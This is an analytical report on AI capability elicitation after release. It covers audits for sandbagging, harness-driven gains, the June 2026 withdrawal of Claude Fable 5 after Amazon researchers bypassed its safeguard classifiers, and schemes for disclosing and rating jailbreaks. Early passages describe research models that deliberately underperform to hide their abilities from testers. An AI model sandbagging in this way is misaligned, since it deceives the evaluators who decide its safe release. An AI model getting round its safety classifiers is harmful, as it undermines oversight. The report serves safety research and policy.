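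Safety tests could miss an ability that nobody can demonstrate. Clymer points out that a model may do best with strategies no human would use. On one set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training a model to copy those experts could make it worse at the tasks. An outsider who finds such a strategy after release may get results that the developer's fine-tuning would never have revealed.

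*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams over sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other team had 160 person-hours to find out which, using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

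Yet training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team did badly because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to tell them apart and can use the higher score. But training on other tasks, where the models weren't hiding anything, didn't restore their performance.

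Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to avoid the answers that reinforcement learning would have rewarded. On biology and AI research tasks, the models' abilities stayed hidden throughout reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on examples quickly brought them back. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes another method testers can use, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. On 11 password-locked models, this method worked as well as fine-tuning.

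These experiments support making fine-tuning a standard part of safety tests, especially if good examples are available. They provide much less evidence about the harnesses in the earlier cases. Greenblatt and colleagues say their method can't show what a model might gain from tools, software built around it or long training that teaches it something new. All the locked models were also artificial, and an ability that a researcher has just hidden may be easier to find than one that nobody has ever used.

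### Whether the base model sets the limit

The main objection to this argument is that outsiders can't do much. A harness can't make a weak model highly capable, and a laboratory with the weights, huge amounts of compute and expert staff will usually get more out of a model than outsiders can. METR's experiment with GPT-4 supports this, since OpenAI's further training improved the model's performance about three times as much as METR's changes did. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on a vast range of tasks, which probably brings out many of the capabilities that outsiders once had to discover.

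Goemans and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that cheap enhancements still let more people reach a harmful level of ability. If a free harness lets a cheap model do what once took a frontier model and an expert team, there are more possible attackers even though the maximum ability hasn't changed. They point out that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

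They also argue that better base models can make outsiders' work more valuable, because only a capable model can make use of a complicated harness. The evidence is mixed. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from elaborate harnesses on the harder questions. On the easier questions, the weakest model was usually the most sensitive to the harness. Qian and colleagues also found larger gains for the weaker of the two models they tried to improve.

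The reply doesn't show that developers regularly underestimate their best models. They probably don't miss much on coding, where they have strong commercial reasons to get the best performance from a model. Outsiders seem more likely to find unexpected gains in fields that developers care less about, and with older or cheaper models. By the time a better harness appears, the developer has usually moved on to the next model, while people are still using the old one.

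## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government forced the company to withdraw it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. The bypass didn't give the model a new ability, but much of the argument that followed was about how much it let people do that they couldn't already do with other tools.

### June 9: a public version of Mythos

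On June 9, two months after limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model in the same class. It gave trusted partners Mythos 5, which had its hacking safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to the public with those safeguards in place.

The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests and answers about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still get only harmless help.

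According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its staff, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release. Outsiders in a bug bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unblocks a wide range of harmful abilities. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. Another outside tester sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques, but the model complied with none of the requests.

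All these results come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the release was safe. But it said that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It hoped to make them so slow and costly to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

### June 11: how the finding reached the White House

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing Fable, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a previously arranged call about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

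That version relies on two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, and other reports differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it isn't clear whether Amazon volunteered the finding. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it doesn't share the details.

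Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. This gave Amazon a strong financial reason not to damage Anthropic, and may have made its warning more convincing.

### June 12: the directive

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

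The government apparently wanted the models taken offline. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the company would have to do this, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The two sides disagree about much of what happened before the letter. The table combines public statements with what unnamed sources told Axios, first in one account and then two days later for *They screwed us* (2026). Every claim in the table comes from an interested party.

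| Question | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the launch? | Anthropic failed to honour the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed on June 2 | The government explicitly approved it |
| How much warning did Anthropic get on June 12? | Officials spent hours trying to get it to pull the model | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
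| Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem? | Yes, Amodei dismissed it as not serious | No |
| How serious was the bypass? | It made a "cyber weapon" usable | It revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |

The bypass can't have been the government's only concern, because the directive also covered Mythos 5, whose hacking safeguards had already been lifted. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked.

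Officials may also have suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this to one unnamed person. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

### What the government explained and what it kept back

The Commerce Department didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and printed it on June 16. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries,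 including China and Russia.

Gizmodo notes that Lutnick's letter mentioned neither cybersecurity nor the conversation with Jassy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick didn't explain what military intelligence services might do with the models. Officials made their case about the bypass elsewhere, mainly in anonymous briefings and an X post by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass and that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly after Amodei refused to act.

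In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests. If Jassy's call on Thursday prompted those tests and they informed the ultimatum, the testers had less than a day. The public has seen no results showing how dangerous the bypass was.

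Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued soon after the withdrawal that the department could end the speculation about its motives by explaining what the threat was, what Anthropic had to fix, and whether other models had the same weakness. The last point mattered because the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

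### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had the power to do this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), one of the first analyses, called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. It distinguished controls on the model's weights, on dangerous answers and on all use of the model. Export law fits the weights best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some Anthropic employees and no ordinary users. Some answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. Banning foreigners from all use of the model is much harder to justify, unless its safeguards are so weak that dangerous answers will get through.

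The department's past decisions count against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

One possible reply is that letting foreigners use a model might amount to handing over the technology if they can copy its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on a huge number of the original's answers. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that people can also recover a finished program's source code, with difficulty, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners still exempt finished programs.

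Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### How much the bypass added

Anthropic already knew that the model was very good at hacking. It had built the safeguard classifiers for that reason, and it was giving trusted partners a version without them. The case is therefore a safeguard bypass rather than a capability gain found after release.

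Two equally successful bypasses can differ greatly in the harm they make possible. For example, a bypass that lets users find six flaws in a program gives attackers nothing new if a free model can find the same six, but it gives them five more flaws if the free model can find only one.

Anthropic said that Amazon's finding was like the first case. For *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tested whether weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Several, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a result Anthropic hadn't mentioned in its June 12 statement. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

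Many security experts agreed that the bypass added little. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. According to SC Media, the letter's signers called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said the bypass had only enabled a kind of defensive code review that other models also offered.

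Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, but her judgement of it was her own. After reading it, she wrote, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She considered the work something defenders need from any AI model, and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with what the report contained.

Anthropic did call the finding a bypass. It said that Fable's safeguards block some tasks as a precaution, even though they are unlikely to be dangerous, and that Amazon's method had unblocked one of them. On this account, Moussouris was right that the result was harmless, but the safeguard had still failed to work as designed.

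Anthropic's comparison with weaker models leaves some doubt because the company didn't describe how much help those models received. The amount of help had made a great difference when Stanislav Fort and Semgrep tested other models on flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's argument about its own model was much like the one Fort had made about Mythos two months before.

Amazon's report also covers only what its researchers got out of Fable. A government could reasonably worry that someone with more time might have used the same method to find something worse. Anthropic says the method was too narrow for that. This may well be true, but Anthropic had a stake in the answer because Fable was its product.

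If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone from misuse of this finding, because attackers could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that no government can recall.

### Whether Anthropic launched too soon

The accusation that Anthropic had been careless came mainly from the government's side. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release and was "overly confident". An official complained that Anthropic knew someone might get past the safeguards and released the model anyway.

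That complaint would apply to every leading model, since no developer knows how to make one that nobody can jailbreak. The better argument is that Anthropic moved quickly with an unusually dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted on launch day that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic had also written that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking too much.

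Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. CEPA, a think tank, criticised the government for disabling a model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, although both the US and Britain had reviewed it before release. If the bypass Amazon found unblocked only routine work, it is weak evidence that the safeguards were inadequate for the serious attacks they were mainly meant to stop.

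Some outsiders worried more about the effect on other companies. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that developers might keep more models to themselves and become less willing to tell the government about weaknesses. Anthropic had given officials early access to Mythos and warned them about the model's hacking abilities, but its relationship with the government had deteriorated anyway.

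### June 30: the controls end

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the first weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, and CAISI and the NSA told it that its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but the first repair didn't fully stop Amazon's method.

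On June 26, Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The unblocked cases matter because people can try more than once. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attempts with the same technique would probably fail for the same reasons, and Anthropic could notice a user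 who kept trying.

The 99% also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a different one. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same flaws, although it may have safeguards that prevent this.

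Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so Anthropic could add the classifier for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model couldn't have done.

Anthropic also made several commitments on June 30:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier and wider access before release. They will be able to test both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
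- When someone finds a significant bypass or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, tell the relevant officials and share the new safeguards so that they can test them. It will also show the government its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint security research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will help to develop a voluntary standard for testing and securing the most advanced models across the industry.

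Anthropic had strong reasons to satisfy the government when it made these promises, because it had just lost its best products for almost three weeks and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It didn't say how many days before release the testers would get a model, or how soon it would report a bypass.

### No agreed way to judge the finding

When Amazon's report reached a cabinet secretary, there was no accepted way to measure how serious the problem it described was. Officials believed they had "proof" of a national security problem, according to a Politico report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic thought what mattered was whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Moussouris asked whether the same work would be useful to defenders. They could all have agreed on what Fable did and still disagreed about whether to withdraw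 it.

Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which bypasses to treat as urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale couldn't have helped officials decide whether to trust Anthropic, but it could have made the comparison with weaker models a normal part of reports like Amazon's, so that officials had the result before deciding to shut down Fable.

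## Reporting a method that makes a released model more dangerous

Amazon's researchers knew to tell Anthropic about the bypass they found in Fable 5, because the company ran the model and could change its safeguards. It is much less clear whom to tell about a harness that makes a dozen released models better at breaking into computer networks. Most proposals for handling such discoveries borrow from software security, where researchers and companies have argued for decades about how to report dangerous flaws.

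### How researchers report flaws in software

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular web server reveals stored passwords when it receives a very long request. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the server's maker privately and waits a few months before publishing, so that the maker can release a fix first. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers until users can defend against it, and the deadline gives the maker a reason not to ignore the report.

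When several companies' products share a flaw, somebody has to coordinate their response. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). It receives reports, arranges fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories afterwards. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders improved security and led companies to release fixes much sooner.

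Safeguard bypasses fit this practice fairly well, since there is a developer to tell and usually something to repair. Anthropic says bypasses are generally harder to find and patch than software flaws, though. Google has argued that bypasses take such long-term work to fix that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of bypasses after their builders have seen a few examples.

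### Why a better harness doesn't fit

When a harness improves a model, the developer may have nothing to patch, because the model is doing what it was built to do, only better. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can block dangerous requests or ban accounts, but it can't stop the model from checking and revising its work without making it much less useful to other users.

The harness may also work on rival models, as Poetiq's programming harness apparently did. If so, a private report to one developer leaves the others uninformed, and even if all of them are told, they cannot change copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

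The finder may not realise there is anything to report. Poetiq published its puzzle solver, as many research teams would, but the same kind of refinement loop also works for finding flaws in software. Someone who writes a harness for debugging accounting programs has no particular reason to consider whether it could help people break into networks.

Finally, it isn't obvious how long a finder should wait before publishing. In software, finders normally wait until the flaw is fixed. With a harness, they might wait until developers have repeated their safety tests, or until possible victims have strengthened their defences. Strengthening defences could take days for a website and years for a country's hospitals.

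Software researchers already face a similar problem with automated tools. If one person finds a flaw by running a widely available program, an attacker can run the same program and find the flaw before it is fixed. The risk is probably greater for a harness assembled from published ideas.

### When to publish and when to hold back

Publishing the method gives it to defenders and lets other people correct and improve it, as a reader and a blogger did with Stanislav Fort's work on small models. Publication also reaches every developer at once, including those that ignore private reports.

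The case for holding back is that published code gives the method to people who could never have devised it, and publication can't be undone. This matters most when attackers can use the method immediately and defenders need a long time to respond.

How long secrecy delays the spread of a method depends on who else is looking for it. If ten other teams were working independently on similar harnesses, and each had a 5% chance per month of finding the same method, the chance that none would find it within six months would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. With only one other team, it would be 0.95^6, or about 74%. Secrecy is therefore much more useful for an unusual method that relies on rare expertise than for the next obvious improvement to a popular harness.

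Whether to publish a method also depends on the kind of task it helps with. Anthropic notes that security professionals have long considered finding software flaws and disclosing them responsibly to be beneficial overall, because defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. It still blocks Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically. By that reasoning, a harness that finds flaws is a better candidate for publication than one that turns them into working attacks. A method that helped someone make a dangerous microbe would be a poor candidate, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be fixed quickly.

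Someone who finds such a method can also publish the size of the gain without the code, or give the method to defenders first. These are reasonable compromises, but attackers still learn from the announcement that the gain is possible and roughly where to look.

### A government clearing point

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) is the proposal that best fits capability gains, and it predates most of the cases. It suggests a system for reporting abilities that could seriously threaten public safety or security, termed dual-use because many of them also help defenders. O'Brien and colleagues developed the plan through interviews with 66 experts from government, companies, universities and research organisations.

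The system would work as follows:

1. A finder sends evidence of the ability to the model's developer and to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The finder could be the developer itself, a contracted tester, a government evaluator or an independent researcher.
2. The coordinator decides which reports are serious and passes them to the agency responsible for that kind of danger.
3. The agency checks the finding and brings in others who can reduce the harm, such as AI companies, cloud providers or companies that make DNA to order.
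4. These defenders act before the ability becomes widely known.

In one of their scenarios, a developer finds partway through training that its model is far better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer reports this and tightens security around the model. Government agencies then use the model to find and repair flaws in several industries. When a hostile country develops a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

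In that scenario, the fix is made to the infrastructure rather than the model, so the approach suits a harness that has no patch. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that governments could order tests of other models with similar enhancements, to learn whether those models have the same ability. This is the right response to a harness that may work on many models.

They say the plan can work only if attackers don't yet know about the ability or can't get access to a system that has it. The developer in the scenario meets both conditions because the model is unreleased. If an outsider finds a harness for an open-weight model, access is already unrestricted, so the plan depends on keeping the method secret, and a single social media post would reveal it.

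O'Brien and colleagues planned to start with the most advanced models. They expected that harnesses and other enhancements might later give weaker models the same abilities, so the system might have to take reports from more people. In their second scenario, which is closer to a post-release gain, improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens, and the government has time to develop countermeasures only gradually.

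The interviews also turned up reasons why people don't report:

- Companies feared that the government would leak their trade secrets.
- Someone who got a model to work out classified nuclear information might be breaking the law by receiving it.
- Checking whether a model can design an illegal drug could mean making the drug.
- Employees who had signed non-disclosure agreements had no whistleblower protection.
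- Independent researchers had no clear office to contact.

A coordinator with legal powers could solve some of these problems, but it would create new ones. If nobody defines which abilities matter, cautious companies may send in so many reports that the staff miss the serious ones. A store of dangerous methods would attract spies. Other governments might suspect the US of collecting the methods for its own use, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that the US might have to show that it doesn't intend to turn a reported ability into a weapon.

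The plan by O'Brien and colleagues also built on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Judging by its name, the clearinghouse is only for vulnerabilities, so it covers at most part of the plan.

### One report to every affected developer

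Another group of researchers has focused on helping outsiders report problems in AI systems of all kinds. According to MIT AI Risk's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, they first argued for legal protection for good-faith security research and for extending coordinated disclosure in AI beyond security flaws. They then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations.

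Legal protection, or safe harbour, normally means a company's promise not to take action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Researchers who study bypasses need it because asking a model for harmful output usually violates the developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing promises may not cover these researchers, since companies often exclude bypasses from their ordinary security programmes. Building a harness and testing it on puzzles breaks no rules, but checking whether it also helps with cyberattacks might, so careful builders have a reason not to check unless they are protected.

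The second part of the idea is to share each report with everyone it affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a coordination centre that would label reports and let organisations subscribe to the labels. Meta could follow reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, while a government agency followed those with consequences for cybersecurity. A report on a harness could be labelled with every model that somebody had tested it on, but the labels would leave out models that nobody had tried.

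FLARE-AI puts part of this into practice. A finder fills in a single form, and the tool can pass the report to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure to the affected developers and to companies that build on their models. They can also add the problem to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

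The tool is still a demonstration, and it delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. Its wide definition of a flaw might cover an unexpected ability. But CERT/CC's process relies on someone being able to fix the problem, and if the report describes a good harness, the recipients may have nothing to fix.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A report is more useful if its recipients can agree on how serious the finding is, which they couldn't do with Amazon's report on Fable 5. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a first version of the scale it had begun drafting with its partners, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

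Assessors score a bypass on four axes. The first two describe what it gives an attacker, and the other two describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What assessors consider | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | The model works at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
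| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | One specific flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

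The sum of the scores determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the bypass has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the bypass is more dangerous when combined with another. This rule prevents a developer from arguing a high score down, although a developer that does its own scoring could still give low marks on the axes.

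Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a bypass that produces a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples involves Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic imagines that someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain and the severity are both large. If the same thing happened today, the gain would be zero, because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it.

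If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws, this approach would give the bypass Amazon found a low rating, possibly CJS-0. The comparison with weaker models is sensible, but Anthropic used it to defend itself in June, so the company has an interest in a scale where that comparison decides the rating.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* questions whether the companies whose models are being rated should control the scale, and favors an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. Its author helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI, so the recommendation is not neutral either.

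The more important criticism, drawn from experience with CVSS, is that a severity score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether a particular company is exposed to it. Similarly, the same AI bypass could be a nuisance in a shop's chatbot but a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that considers these factors. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended a version of that method for dangerous AI abilities in 2024.

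### Scoring an invented harness

The scale is for bypasses, so it doesn't cover a harness that bypasses nothing. But scoring such a harness on it shows what a scale for capability gains would need.

In a hypothetical example, a retired accountant builds a harness that helps a cheap model find mistakes in household budgets. The model finds 12 of 100 planted mistakes by itself and 71 with the harness. An expensive model that anyone can use finds 75 without help. The scale can be applied to this harmless task by replacing "attacker" with "user".

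The harness rates CJS-0 because people could already get the same result, so the capability gain is about zero. It might get a point if it is much cheaper, since Mitchell reports that a large saving in time or resources can also count. But the cheap model's developer had measured 12 when the correct figure was at least 71. If the task had been dangerous, the developer's safety test would have been badly wrong, and the low rating would have given nobody a reason to recheck it.

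Now suppose the expensive model finds only 20 of the mistakes, and every axis runs from 0 to 4 like the first. The harness might get 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth because it also handles invoices and stock lists, 4 for ease because it runs with one command, and 4 for discoverability because the accountant has put it on a public website. The total is 13 out of 16, which seems about right for a method that makes a large new ability available to anyone.

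The accountant then finds that the harness works equally well with five other models, two of them open-weight. The total is still 13, because breadth is measured by the number of tasks and targets, not models. The independent bounty programme 0DIN already uses an alternative, described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, that scores bypasses from 0 to 10, partly by how many models and companies they affect.

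A month later, thousands of people are using the harness with free models. Anyone who scores it again has to compare it with the tools now available, which include the harness itself, so the capability gain falls to zero. For Log4Shell, that result makes sense, because defenders can use the scanners that removed the attacker's advantage to find what to repair. It would make much less sense for a harness that kept finding new ways to break into computers, because its rating would be lowest once everybody had it, when it would do the most harm.

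The scale works well for the narrower question of whether a developer should hurry to repair a particular bypass. To rate a general capability gain, assessors would also need to know how far it exceeds the developer's own test result, how many models it improves, and whether anyone can still restrict those models. Anthropic's rule that assessors may raise a rating when no quick repair exists covers only part of this.

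Anthropic still calls its scale an early draft. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own rating system. It grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, and both sets apply to bypasses but not to better harnesses.

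### Where a finder can go in late 2026

Most places that accept reports from outsiders ask for ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the developers' programmes in August. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments and might benefit from the changes the two propose. But they also describe first-hand experience of the reporting system.

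| Channel | What it accepts | Conditions | Does a pure capability gain fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Bypasses that produce dangerous output in these fields | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement | No |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement | No |
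| Security programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Ordinary security flaws, such as access to other users' accounts | Bypasses excluded | No |
| 0DIN | Bypasses that score highly enough on its tests | Researchers submit them for a bounty | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Information shared between member companies | Members only | Possibly |
| FLARE-AI and CERT/CC | Many kinds of AI flaw | Demonstration stage, few recipients | Possibly, if the reviewers treat it as a flaw |

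A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting problems, and Anthropic offers substantial rewards for universal bypasses of its defences. But Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement covers even bypasses the company has fixed, and OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer and finding. A researcher who finds that a bypass also works on a competitor's model may not be free to tell the competitor.

Anthropic's newer cyber programme is much more open. Researchers can publish once they agree on the timing with the company, and they can report the same bypass to other developers. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company is more open in this programme more because of the pressure it faced over Fable 5 than because of anything special about cyber risks.

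Elsewhere, a report may get no real response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal bypass to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Staff shortages could explain that, but the essay also gives a legal reason for silence, because a company that records a danger may make it easier for victims to prove negligence later.

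Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to let researchers publish a general account after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to let them inform governments and other affected companies. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify all affected developers at once and publish statistics on how long repairs took. These changes would help with bypasses. A clearinghouse could also handle reports of capability gains, but it would have to record when the developer repeated its tests instead of when the developer fixed the problem.

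Government institutes such as Britain's AISI and CAISI in the US would be good places to check a claimed gain, but getting the claim to them is difficult. O'Brien and colleagues described this problem, and two years later Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking companies to let researchers contact governments.

A report about a better harness also needs to contain more than a report about a bypass usually does, because a developer can often check a bypass by trying the prompt. To check a capability gain, the developer needs the harness, the exact model version, the computing budget, and results on tasks the finder didn't use for tuning. It then has to rerun its own dangerous-capability tests with the harness, preferably on its older models as well.

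## What company safety frameworks and laws require after release

A developer's own safety framework and a few recent laws determine whether it must repeat its safety tests when it learns of a better harness for one of its models. Most of these texts focus on changes the developer makes itself, such as releasing a new model. The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering gains found by outsiders, but none of the texts requires much of the outsiders themselves.

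### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

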